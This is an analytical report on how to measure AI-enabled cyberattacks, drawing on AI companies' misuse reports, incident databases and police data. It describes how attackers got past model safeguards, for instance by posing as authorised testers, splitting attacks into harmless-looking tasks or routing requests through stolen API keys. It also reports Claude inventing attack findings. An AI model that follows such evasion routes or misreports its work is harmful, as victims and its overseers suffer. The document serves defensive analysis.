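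This produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. An observation means that the summary described a technique, not that an attack succeeded.

Most users wanted help preparing attacks. About two-thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to develop malware, and a similar share used it to make files or code harder to detect. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to spread from one compromised machine to others on the same network (lateral movement).

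Each account also got a risk score from 0 to 100. The score has three components: how threatening the user is, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their factors:

risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

Multiplying the factors gives a risk of zero if any factor is zero, which makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed. Guru and colleagues add their components instead, so that the score flags worrying cases even when one component is missing or unclear. They describe an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit while experimenting with a coding agent. Multiplication would give this case a score of zero because the user has no malicious intent, even though the model has provided substantial help towards an attack. It would also give zero to someone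 who openly sets out to build malware and succeeds, until investigators found a victim.

Adding the components solves this problem but creates another. As an invented example, suppose each component runs from 0 to 1 and counts for a third of the total.

| Account | User | Model's contribution | Impact | Score by adding | Score by multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware developer with no known victim | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 57 | 0 |
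| State hacking group that uses the model mainly for translation | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 57 | 6 |

Only the first account is much evidence of a dangerous model, even though the two look equally worrying when their components are added together. A security team might well want to investigate both, but for a capability threshold the middle component matters most, and the total can hide it.

Some of the signs that investigators traditionally rely on were poor guides to the score. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques, a range that might once have suggested a well-resourced group. Yet the number of techniques had a correlation of only 0.27 with the score, so it accounts for about 7% of the variation. A user's technical skill predicted the score little better. Lateral movement was the strongest marker, and accounts that used Claude for it scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all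 accounts. Part of that gap may come from the scoring method, since the study describes lateral movement as one of the activities with the highest risk weight.

### Testing the rise as an indicator

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are moving towards riskier activities without having to become more skilled.

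Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 22.6 percentage points. If the 832 accounts were split roughly evenly between the two periods, the gap is more than six times its standard error, which is the typical size of a gap produced by chance alone.

Better detection is harder to rule out, and Guru and colleagues accept that it may have contributed. They also selected the accounts, including only those for which Anthropic had enough detail to identify the techniques. The share therefore depends on which accounts Anthropic manages to catch and document. In terms of odds, meaning the number of higher-risk accounts for every low-risk one:

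observed odds = true odds × (chance of documenting a higher-risk account ÷ chance of documenting a low-risk account)

The observed odds rose from about 0.50 to 1.28. A change in detection alone could explain this if the ratio in brackets had grown to about two and a half times its earlier value.

Suppose 2,000 malicious accounts were active in each half-year, and 400 of them were medium risk or higher. If Anthropic documented 100 of those 400 in the first half, and 200 of the other 1,600, a third of its sample would be medium risk or higher. If it documented 255 of the 400 in the second half, and again 200 of the rest, that share would rise to 56% even though the attackers hadn't changed.

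Better detection almost certainly explains some of the published rise, because after its 2025 cases Anthropic built new detectors for live intrusions, which tend to score highly. Some evidence also points to a real change. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, so Anthropic was probably not just documenting accounts in more detail. Users also shifted from preparation to work inside networks. Looking up the user accounts on a system rose by 8.9%, while developing tools fell by 12%. But better detection of live intrusions would also produce this shift. A real rise seems likely, though it could be much smaller than the published one.

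The study also concludes that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a rise in the share of higher-risk accounts cannot establish that. If stricter safeguards drove away casual users and left the determined ones, the share of higher-risk accounts would rise while their number stayed the same. To track the number of higher-risk accounts, Anthropic would need to publish how many it found in each period, along with how many people were using Claude and how much effort it put into detection.

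The cutoff also matters because it probably falls in the middle of the range, where scores are crowded and a small change moves many accounts between low and medium. The average score was 46.8, and somewhat under half of the accounts reached medium over the year as a whole.

If Anthropic had promised to act when the share passed 50%, it would have had to do so, but nobody could have said with confidence whether the models, the attackers or the detectors had changed. Anthropic could narrow down the cause by running its newest detectors on a random sample of older activity, if it still has the records, and by publishing the model's contribution separately from the total.

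Rare, extreme cases also barely change the share. A Chinese espionage group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 got the maximum score of 100, but one more account among 832 moves the share by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Counting techniques would not have singled out the group either, because it used 30, as did some accounts that Anthropic rated low risk. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's danger to the software it had built around Claude to chain the techniques together. The MITRE catalogue has no category for such software.

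### The November 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's earlier threat reports described growing automation. The first, in March 2025, covered a business that ran online influence campaigns for paying clients. In August, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. Claude helped break into networks and analysed the victims' finances to suggest how much ransom to demand. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

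Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, describes a campaign in which people had a much smaller role. Anthropic detected it in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

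The group had built a framework that broke each attack into small tasks, handed them to several copies of Claude and kept track of the results. Its operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Each task looked legitimate on its own. People chose the targets and approved major steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking into it. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and called this the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention.

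The sustained activity eventually set off Anthropic's detection systems. Investigators spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as they found them. They used Claude extensively to analyse the data.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

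Some security researchers publicly doubted the report soon after it appeared. One complaint was that it contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that defenders can look for in their own systems. Without these, other firms had little to search for and no easy way to confirm the report. Sceptics also questioned whether attackers could get such reliable work from a model that often frustrated legitimate users, and noted that the hacking tools were ordinary. Anthropic's account partly supports both points, since Claude made things up and the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools.

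The figure of 80 to 90% is also somewhat doubtful, because the report does not define a unit of work. Its two worked examples give working times. In one, Claude works for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Measured by time, the human share in the two examples is between 1% and 14%. Measured by importance, it could be much higher, because people designed the framework, picked the targets and made the main decisions. The figure is reasonable evidence that Claude did most of the routine labour, but it does not measure uplift.

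If the account is broadly right, a model still carried out most stages of an attack on real organisations, some of them large and presumably well defended, which a laboratory test cannot demonstrate. This is relevant to Tier 2 of OpenAI's cyber threshold, but that tier is about uplift to small organisations, and GTG-1002 was a well-resourced group that could probably have hacked many of the same targets without Claude.

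### What changed by September 2026

Anthropic's next threat report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and contains cases that come closer to that description. A single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14 of them. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data for extortion, used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

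In another case, a Chinese-speaking team used Claude to search security products for new vulnerabilities around the clock. One of the team's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Two members were undergraduates, although one had interned at a security company.

Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and that the method it exposed in November 2025 has spread to every class of attacker it investigated. But in their study of the forums, Hughes and colleagues saw no major disruption to hacking as late as July 2026. Both accounts could be accurate, because Hughes and colleagues studied what ordinary forum members were doing, while Anthropic picked out its most striking cases.

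The forum studies are therefore better evidence about the typical criminal, while Anthropic's cases are better evidence about what the most capable users can achieve. A few well-documented cases could be enough to show that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Waiting until the average forum member can do what these users did would leave much less time to respond.

Uplift is harder to measure. Anthropic considers it in terms of speed, scale and depth, but has no control group. The activist may have been an excellent programmer who would have got into several of the 14 organisations without AI.

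AI companies can get some idea of what their users don't know from what they ask. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes North Korean workers who had obtained remote programming jobs under false identities. They asked Claude for help with basic coding, routine emails and the meaning of an emoticon, and Anthropic concluded that they could not do their jobs without Claude.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about a British ransomware seller who advertised on Dread and other forums, charging $400 to $1,200 for products he seemed unable to build alone. Forum members could see the products, but Anthropic could also see how much help he had asked its model for. However, skilled programmers often ask models to do things they could do themselves, so a request for help does not prove that the user depended on it.

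### No misuse of the strongest models?

Only one case in the September 2026 report involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Someone had used one of them for illicit distillation, which means training another model on its answers to copy its abilities. The cyberattack cases all involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company wrote that it had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos.

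This may well be because the safeguards on Fable and the vetting for Mythos worked. Attackers were interested in better models. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, including attacking other AI companies, and failed every time. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, the company's classifiers limited a researcher to its weakest models.

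But Anthropic's view of its users is far from complete. The activist worked for a month entirely through stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. He mixed his requests with the owners' requests. Resellers can funnel many people's requests through a single account. Some attackers also run other models on their own computers, where Anthropic can't see them.

Anthropic discovered attackers who used stolen keys and resellers to access its weaker models. If many people had been misusing Fable in the same ways, Anthropic would probably have noticed some of them. But the classifiers that block dangerous requests to Fable are also one of the main ways Anthropic detects misuse, so a user who makes a dangerous request look innocent may avoid being either blocked or detected.

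The significance of finding no cases depends on how likely Anthropic was to catch each one. If five groups had misused Fable for serious attacks, and Anthropic had a one-in-two chance of catching each independently, the chance of finding none would be (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. With a one-in-ten chance, it would be (9/10)⁵, or about 59%. Anthropic's finding is therefore good evidence against widespread, clumsy misuse, but weak evidence against misuse by a few careful groups.

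The models were also available for only part of the period, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited access to it.

### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI also publishes misuse reports, which mostly count operations. The June edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described ten cases. The October edition included hacking groups from several countries. OpenAI concluded that attackers were fitting AI into their existing ways of working instead of building new ones around it.

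OpenAI's 2026 reports have mostly concerned scams and influence operations. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a fake dating agency, run from Cambodia, that used a chatbot and human operators to charm young Indonesian men into making increasingly large payments. OpenAI thought the network was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. The scammers' messages suggested that they were taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

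The Cambodian network that WhatsApp reported was a different operation, based around the town of Poipet. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, the network ran romance scams, fake investments and bogus police schemes. IT之家 reports that total losses are unknown, although some scammers mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars. An AI company can see a scammer drafting a message but usually can't see the victim's bank transfer.

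In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described an elaborate fake think tank that had apparently reached only small audiences. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on October 8, covered one Russian and one Iranian influence operation. The Russian one had set up a research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the centre's published work seemed to be genuine research by local staff who did not know they were working for Russians.

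OpenAI generally treats AI as one tool among several. In February it noted that some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, probably because some of the accounts that posted them were more popular than others. For the fake dating agency, targeted advertising seemed to matter a great deal. Anthropic, by contrast, writes that AI has removed the gap in labour and tools between state hackers and individuals.

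OpenAI and Anthropic mostly describe different crimes. Coding agents can increasingly do the skilled labour that hacking requires in large amounts, but a language model cannot by itself supply the audience that scammers and propagandists need. OpenAI's cautious remarks about hackers also date from October 2025, before the models of 2026. The difference in tone is therefore weak evidence that the companies disagree about what AI can do, and no evidence that Claude attracts more dangerous users than ChatGPT. Comparing their users would require a measure such as malicious accounts found per million users, with the same definitions and similar effort put into detection at both companies.

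One of OpenAI's February cases shows how little a refusal may achieve. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI learned this only because the user came back. If the user had edited the reports elsewhere, OpenAI's records would have shown only a successful refusal.

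### Can outsiders trust the reports?

Outsiders cannot check most of what these reports contain, because the companies hold the conversations and publish summaries of them. In Anthropic's August 2025 report, even the sample prompts and ransom notes are simulated. Verizon did use some of the 832-account study's results in its annual report on data breaches, but Anthropic supplied the analysis.

The companies also have something to gain from publishing these reports. A report that a model can run most of an espionage campaign is both a warning and an advertisement for the model. Anthropic ended its November 2025 report by arguing that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence, and urged security teams to experiment with AI. Openness can also be good for business. Constellation Research, an analyst firm, wrote in *Anthropic* (2025), its note on the August report, that the company was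 "winning enterprise credibility with the transparency".

Outside evidence is the best answer to these doubts, and it exists for a number of cases. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a case study on phishing, describes ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking. One account's registered email address had reportedly also sent phishing messages. A second *Cyber Operation* (2025) study found overlaps with a Trellix report on attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions. In a third *Cyber Operation* (2025) study, OpenAI linked users to Russian-speaking criminal groups because they had posted evidence of their work on Telegram.

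Anthropic has similar support for some of its cases. Malware from the Russian-speaking developer appeared on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code. In July 2026 Microsoft published its own report on how a Russian espionage group, which appears in Anthropic's September report, had infected hotel guests' devices. The September report also includes indicators of compromise for several cases, which partly answers the critics of Anthropic's November 2025 report.

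This evidence mainly confirms that the attackers and their attacks were real. What matters most for a capability threshold is how much the model contributed, which is much harder to confirm because the best evidence is in the attackers' conversations with the model.

Another reply is that the reports contain plenty of embarrassing material. Anthropic admitted that Claude had invented findings during the espionage campaign. It also wrote in September 2026 that Claude had helped a Chinese surveillance operation over many sessions without being stopped by its safeguards. A company that only wanted to advertise would probably have left these details out. They make the reports more credible, although admitting that criminals got a lot of help from Claude also implies that Claude is useful.

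Commercial incentives could lead a company to understate misuse as well as exaggerate it. Anthropic has an interest in reporting that nobody has used its most valuable models for cyberattacks. Outsiders have less chance of checking that claim than of checking a published case, which a victim or a security firm may recognise. An independent auditor could test the claim by searching a sample of the company's records. METR has already seen private Anthropic data as part of its review of the company's assessment of automated research.

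## Evidence from intrusions, incident records and police reports

An AI company can read what an attacker asked its model to do, but it usually can't see what the attacker does after the model answers. People who investigate break-ins instead work from incident telemetry, the evidence that attacks leave behind, such as malware, server logs and recovered prompts. This evidence shows what happened to the victim, and it can reveal attacks that used open-weight models, which no developer could have monitored. ITPro reports that a Chinese-linked group ran a local model on compromised cloud systems during a campaign against US medical facilities. But investigators have to establish that an attacker used a model before they can learn anything about the model's abilities from the attack.

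### How investigators recognise AI

The best evidence is the attacker's prompts. Coding agents such as Claude Code log the user's requests on the user's computer, so an investigator who obtains the logs can read what the attacker wanted and how the work went.

Malware that contacts a model while it runs is almost as conclusive, because its author has to write the request into the code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state group APT28 used against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL poses as an image generator while it queries Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model, for Windows commands that collect information about the computer and copy the user's documents. It then runs whatever commands the model returns.

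PROMPTSTEAL clearly uses AI, but a competent programmer could have put the same commands into the malware directly. The case is therefore weak evidence that the model gave APT28 a new ability.

Inferring AI use from code style takes more interpretation. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. Criminals had planned to use it on a large scale against a popular web-based tool for administering computer systems. The exploit let someone with a valid password skip the second login check. The script had many tutorial-like explanations, a tidy textbook layout, and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. Google concluded with high confidence that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to turn it into an exploit, though it did not think the model was Gemini.

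The style is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but not that a model found the flaw. A skilled criminal could have found it unaided and then asked a model to write the code. Google also cites the type of flaw as evidence. The tool's developer had built in an exception that contradicted the login rule, a logic error of a kind that language models are good at spotting and conventional scanners tend to miss. Discovery by a model is therefore plausible, but people find such errors too. It matters whether a model found the flaw because finding new flaws is much closer to OpenAI's higher cyber tiers than writing a neat script is.

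Some malware contains clearer signs that a model helped write it. Comments in CANFAIL, a program that Russian-linked intruders used in Ukraine, identify blocks of code that are never used. Google thinks the attackers asked a model for filler code to disguise the malicious part, and that the model added the comments labelling it.

Speed is the weakest of these signs, since ordinary scripts are fast too. Quick recovery from unexpected failures looks more like the work of an AI agent, but a skilled team might also manage it.

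An investigator can combine such clues with a prior guess about how common AI use is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the attacker used AI ÷ chance if not)

Suppose that 60% of AI-written malware contains tutorial-like comments, against 5% of human-written malware. If an investigator thinks that one malware author in ten uses AI, finding such comments multiplies the odds of AI use by 12, from 1:9 to 12:9, a probability of 57%. If the investigator thinks that half of them do, the same comments raise the probability to 92%. So as AI use spreads, investigators can reasonably attribute more cases to AI on the same evidence, and the number of attributed cases may rise faster than actual use. Attackers can lower the number by telling the model to leave out the comments.

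### Prompts from attackers' computers

*Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompt logs from tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which Cisco's threat research group, Talos, had collected from attackers' machines. The attackers used these tools to write malware, run criminal operations on a larger scale and look for vulnerabilities.

The quality of the tools depended heavily on the user's skill. Novices could put together malicious tools that technically worked, but the tools did little and their makers could hardly improve them. Advanced users got the models to build what Biasini calls "astonishing capabilities". Among the accounts Anthropic banned, by contrast, a user's skill was a poor predictor of the risk score. The findings probably differ because a novice with dangerous plans can get a high risk score, whereas Talos could judge how good the resulting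 tools were. If Talos is right, then in mid-2026 models were adding to the abilities of skilled attackers more than they were making up for a lack of skill.

Safeguards did little to stop the attackers in the logs. Most told the model they had permission, and it complied. One switched to an uncensored model after meeting resistance. Another, who was building tools to knock websites offline, met some resistance from a model only after the tools were finished.

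Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, found forum users complaining that jailbreaks rarely lasted a week. This may be partly because security testers need much the same help as attackers, so it is hard to refuse someone who claims to be authorised. The samples also differ, because someone who keeps getting refusals may give up and complain on a forum, while someone who succeeds keeps working and leaves a long log.

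The logs are biased toward careless attackers, because those are the ones whose logs Talos could obtain. Some of the people hunting for vulnerabilities wanted bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws, so some of this activity may not have been criminal. The logs are still the best evidence here on capability, because they record the request, the model's help and the product, but they can't be used to estimate how many attackers use AI.

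### Three servers in 13 minutes

*Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026), published by Microsoft on December 1, 2026, describes an attack on an unnamed internet service provider, a case that rests on weaker evidence. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), the intruders got in through a custom web application on a Linux server and obtained login details for a database. About seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft could recover, they were querying subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers.

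They then looked through the server's settings, found an upload function on a connected system, and used it to plant web shells on three more servers. A web shell is a small script that lets an intruder run commands on a server through its website. All three were in place within 13 minutes. When the servers could not connect directly to the outside, the intruders found one that could and routed traffic through it.

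Microsoft described the techniques as largely familiar, but the way the operation dealt with failure stood out. After a failed login, it changed the account, the service name or the route and tried again. It repaired a faulty program for reading scan results, and tested one of its tools against a simulated reply before using it. It also collected data, spread to other servers and set up relays during overlapping periods.

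None of this proves that AI was involved. The link to AI comes from the address that the hacked servers were contacting, which hosted a control panel for CyberStrikeAI, a platform for testing security with AI. According to Microsoft, the panel ties the attackers to the software but does not show which actions were taken by the operator and which by the AI. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) adds that Microsoft had seen the same habits in seven other intrusions, including ones at a government body, a national rail operator and two universities, and that Microsoft did not go as far as calling the attack fully autonomous.

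The 13 minutes also exclude whatever the attackers did before the first recovered command, such as choosing the target and finding a way in. The figure shows that an operation using these tools can move through a poorly separated network faster than many defenders could react. That speed reflects the attackers and their tools together, and Microsoft had no similar attack by the same people without AI to show how much the AI added.

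### Counting ARTEX consoles

Attack tools of this kind are spreading quickly. One is ARTEX, an open-source framework in which language models plan and carry out steps of a break-in. It was written for penetration testing, in which companies pay people to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Operators run ARTEX on their own servers and control it through a web page called a console. Outsiders can count some of these installations because many operators leave the console open to the internet, and every version of ARTEX shows the same small icon in the browser tab.

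Researchers searched for that icon in crawls of the internet from June 1 to November 24, 2026. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026), which links the count to the security firm Intezer, reports 8,427 exposed consoles in all. Fewer than 10 new consoles appeared each week in August. On October 8 the developer removed the code from GitHub, but somebody posted an English translation the same day, and the number of new consoles rose to 900 to 1,300 a week. About 90% of the consoles appeared after the removal.

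The publicity around ARTEX could have caused much of this growth. Many of the consoles belong to researchers and authorised testers, and the count treats each internet address as a new console, so someone who changes servers counts twice. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reported only 1,465 exposed hosts in early November, using data from the scanning company Censys. The figures differ partly because the larger one is a running total over almost six months, the median console was reachable for only eight days, and the number online was still growing quickly when Censys counted.

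A snapshot repeated by the same method would be a better indicator than either number. Shadowserver, a non-profit, now does something close to this. Its *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) announced in late November daily scans for exposed copies of 15 such frameworks. Covering several frameworks should also make the results less sensitive to attackers switching tools. The group behind the internet provider attack had already replaced its CyberStrikeAI console with a renamed version of ARTEX, and a monitor that tracked only CyberStrikeAI would have recorded a decline.

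Even a perfect count of installations would not show what people achieved with a tool. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) indexes 154 open-source attack frameworks. Published reports tie 14 of them to real attacks by 26 groups, and seven to confirmed breaches. Published reports miss a lot, but with thousands of consoles and only a few dozen known groups, most installations have probably not led to a serious break-in. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that these tools can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities and change tactics in response to the target, which makes them dangerous mainly to organisations that are slow to fix known problems.

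### Google's reports as a series

Single cases show what was possible on one occasion. Change over time is easier to see when one observer reports repeatedly on the same question, and Google's threat intelligence group comes closest to doing this. It draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, on how Gemini is used, and on its own tracking of known groups. Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* describes the starting point in January 2025, when Google had seen state-backed groups use language models for translation, research and snippets of code, but had detected no novel offensive capabilities.

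| Report | What Google presented as new | How it qualified the finding |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Malware that calls a model while it runs | The technique was still in its infancy |
| February 2026 | More attempts to copy models through their answers, and malware that has a model write part of its code | No breakthrough capabilities among state hackers or propagandists |
| May 2026 | A zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI | Google may have prevented its use |
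| September 2026 | AI agents that helped build and launch a credential theft operation in under six hours | No end-to-end autonomous zero-day attacks on real targets |
| November 2026 | A framework that exploits patched flaws without human input | Such frameworks leave noisy traces that make them easier to catch |

Some of the firsts were modest. The November 2025 report described at length PROMPTFLUX, a program designed to have Gemini rewrite its code so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it. The rewriting function was switched off in the samples Google examined, and the malware could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described HONESTCUE, which used Gemini to generate code that would download and run a second piece of malware. Google suspected that HONESTCUE was the work of a single developer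 or small group with limited skills who were still testing it.

The September case was more consequential. CyberInsider describes an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and, from there, used an AI coding chatbot with a set of written instructions to scan other targets for weaknesses and collect passwords. The agents fixed errors and changed internet addresses on their own, and the operation compromised thousands of third-party credentials. Google's researchers emphasised that the techniques were old and that what was new was how quickly and independently the agents had combined them.

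A list of firsts can only grow, so it will look like steady escalation even if each first remains an isolated case. Google's reports of what it has not seen are more informative. In February it had found no evidence of criminals using autonomous agents in real attacks. By May it described a suspected Chinese group that had deployed two agent-based tools against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google made both observations, and the first suggests that it wasn't eager to find such cases. It may also have been looking harder by May, but the change is still better evidence of escalation than another first.

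On November 16, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that the activity had crossed "a significant threshold". Google had found a system called exploit_agent running on a server that an attacker had left exposed. Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026) explains that the system compares the code of popular web applications before and after each security patch to find the flaw that the patch repairs. Several language models then draft an exploit, and the system runs it automatically. Organisations that haven't installed the patch yet are vulnerable.

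The server also held data stolen from victims. Most of it pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Comments in Russian showed the user where to enter the keys for the AI models.

Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, calls this the first attack run by AI without a human at any stage of the intrusion. The sentence quoted from Google is narrower and refers to automating "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which covers getting in but not necessarily everything an intruder does afterwards. The server also contained separate scripts for guessing passwords and exploring networks, so some of the stolen data may have come from more ordinary methods. A comment in the configuration file called exploit_agent a "pilot".

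In September, Google had seen no autonomous attacks using *zero-days*, and the November finding also does not quite fill that gap. Exploit_agent worked on flaws that the software's makers had already fixed, and a patch shows roughly where to look. Under OpenAI's framework, this looks like Tier 2, well short of the zero-days in hardened critical systems that Tier 3 requires. If the operator was a small group that could not have done this by hand, exploit_agent would be strong evidence that some models had crossed the Tier 2 threshold. But Google has not identified the operator, and because the system used several models at once, it is hard to say which of them, if any, had crossed the threshold alone.

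Google's counts of vulnerabilities are less useful for this purpose. Otto reports that attackers exploited 22 zero-days in August 2026. The monthly average was 11 earlier in the year and eight in 2025. If zero-days appeared independently at an average of 11 a month, about one month in 400 would have 22 or more, so something had probably changed. But the count includes zero-days that people found without AI, and it may include two from one attack, because criminals chained two flaws that month to break into print servers made by PaperCut. Defenders who use AI to examine attacks may also be catching zero-days they would once have missed.

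Counts of published exploits are even more misleading. After the makers of the programming language PHP patched two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably generated them. An indicator based on their number would have shown a largely false surge in capability.

### The public record of incidents

Miessler's *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database at hackingincidents.ai, compiles cases from many investigators. It covers cyberattacks since 2023 in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected, and held 289 incidents on November 17, 2026. It separates cases in which AI only assisted a person from those in which AI did at least some of the attacking itself.

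| Year | Incidents | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The daily rate of incidents in 2026 was 2.5 times that of 2025. Over the whole period, the database classes 197 incidents as assistance, 67 as semi-autonomous and 25 as attacks that AI ran on its own. Google, however, said it saw its first fully automated exploitation only in the autumn of 2026. Google may not have seen the other cases, but it is more likely that Google and the database define autonomy differently. For example, malware that gets commands from a model runs without a person at the keyboard, but it would not usually be called an autonomous hacker.

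The database grades its evidence in roughly the same order as the clues above. It marks 146 incidents as confirmed, meaning the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator said that AI was used and had supporting evidence such as recovered prompts. Another 110 are marked strong, usually because a security firm inferred AI use from the code. The remaining 33 are marked suspected.

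An incident can be labelled "confirmed" without independent verification. Of the 289 incidents, 57 have two or more independent publishers, 201 have one, and 31 are known only through another incident database. Even if all 57 are confirmed, 89 of the 146 confirmed incidents lack a second independent publisher. For many of these, outsiders must rely on one company's account, often that of the company that made the model.

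The database is open about the fact that it counts published reports and not attacks. Its entries for 2024 show how much this matters. Five of the 27 are state-backed groups that used ChatGPT, all dated February 2024, and OpenAI disclosed them together. Had OpenAI published nothing that month, the year's total would have been almost a fifth lower with the same number of attacks. More generally:

growth in reports = growth in attacks × growth in the chance that an attack ends up in a report

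If that chance rose by half between 2025 and 2026, which is plausible given how much more attention the subject got, then the number of attacks grew by a factor of about 1.7, not 2.5.

A similar bias may affect the share of attacks that AI carried out itself. Agent frameworks are noisy, so investigators recognise them easily, and an agent breaking into a company is more newsworthy than a criminal using a chatbot to correct an email. As routine assistance becomes too ordinary to report, it will drop out of the record, and the recorded share of autonomous attacks will rise. The jump from 16% to 45% is therefore a poor estimate of how attackers' habits changed. Reporting bias is a less plausible explanation for the 79 cases, because publicity cannot produce a credible case where none exists, and there were none at the end of 2024. This database's main use in measuring capability is to identify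 the few best-documented cases.

### Estimating what the catalogues miss

In principle, two incomplete lists can reveal how much both have missed. Ecologists use the method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If catalogue A lists *a* incidents, catalogue B lists *b*, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is:

N = (a × b) ÷ m

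Suppose list A has 200 incidents and list B has 120, with 60 on both. Since A contains half of B's incidents, it presumably contains about half of all incidents, so the total is about 400. The two lists together contain 260 different incidents, so about 140 are missing from both. Allowing only for chance, the total could be between roughly 340 and 460.

The method assumes that being in one list makes an incident no more or less likely to be in the other. Public catalogues violate this assumption because their editors read the same security blogs. If that shared reading raised the overlap from 60 to 90, the formula would give 267 incidents instead of 400, with only 37 missing from both lists. Shared sources therefore make the lists look more complete than they are. The method also cannot estimate the number of attacks that nobody publishes, because those attacks cannot enter either list.

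Both lists must also cover the same kind of event. Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026) lists incidents in which AI agents acted without authorisation, for example by escaping their test environments or misusing credentials, while Miessler's database covers attackers who use AI. Few incidents would belong in both, so the formula would give a very large and meaningless estimate of the number of hidden attacks.

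A better pair would be two lists from different kinds of evidence, such as an AI company's banned accounts and an incident response firm's case files. An attacker's chance of being banned is less closely related to the chance that the victim hires a particular firm. Somebody would still have to match accounts to intrusions, and the result would cover only attacks that used the AI company's models.

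### Police figures

Victims who never hire a security firm may still go to the police. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from the public, received more than 22,000 AI-related complaints for 2025, with losses of $893 million. The average loss was about $40,000 per complaint, although a few very large losses can skew such an average.

Whether a complaint is labelled as AI-related depends heavily on what the victim noticed and chose to mention. Someone who lost money to a cloned voice may never realise it was fake, and someone who fell for a skilled human impostor may blame AI. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 of 100,000 fraud complaints really involve AI. If 40% of those victims notice it, and 5% of the other 90,000 wrongly suspect it, the police record 8,500 AI-related complaints, more than half of them mistakenly. Now suppose that the real number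 doubles to 20,000 while the total and the 5% error rate stay the same, but the fakes get better and only 20% of victims notice. The police then record 8,000 AI-related complaints, fewer than before, even though criminals are using AI more often and more convincingly.

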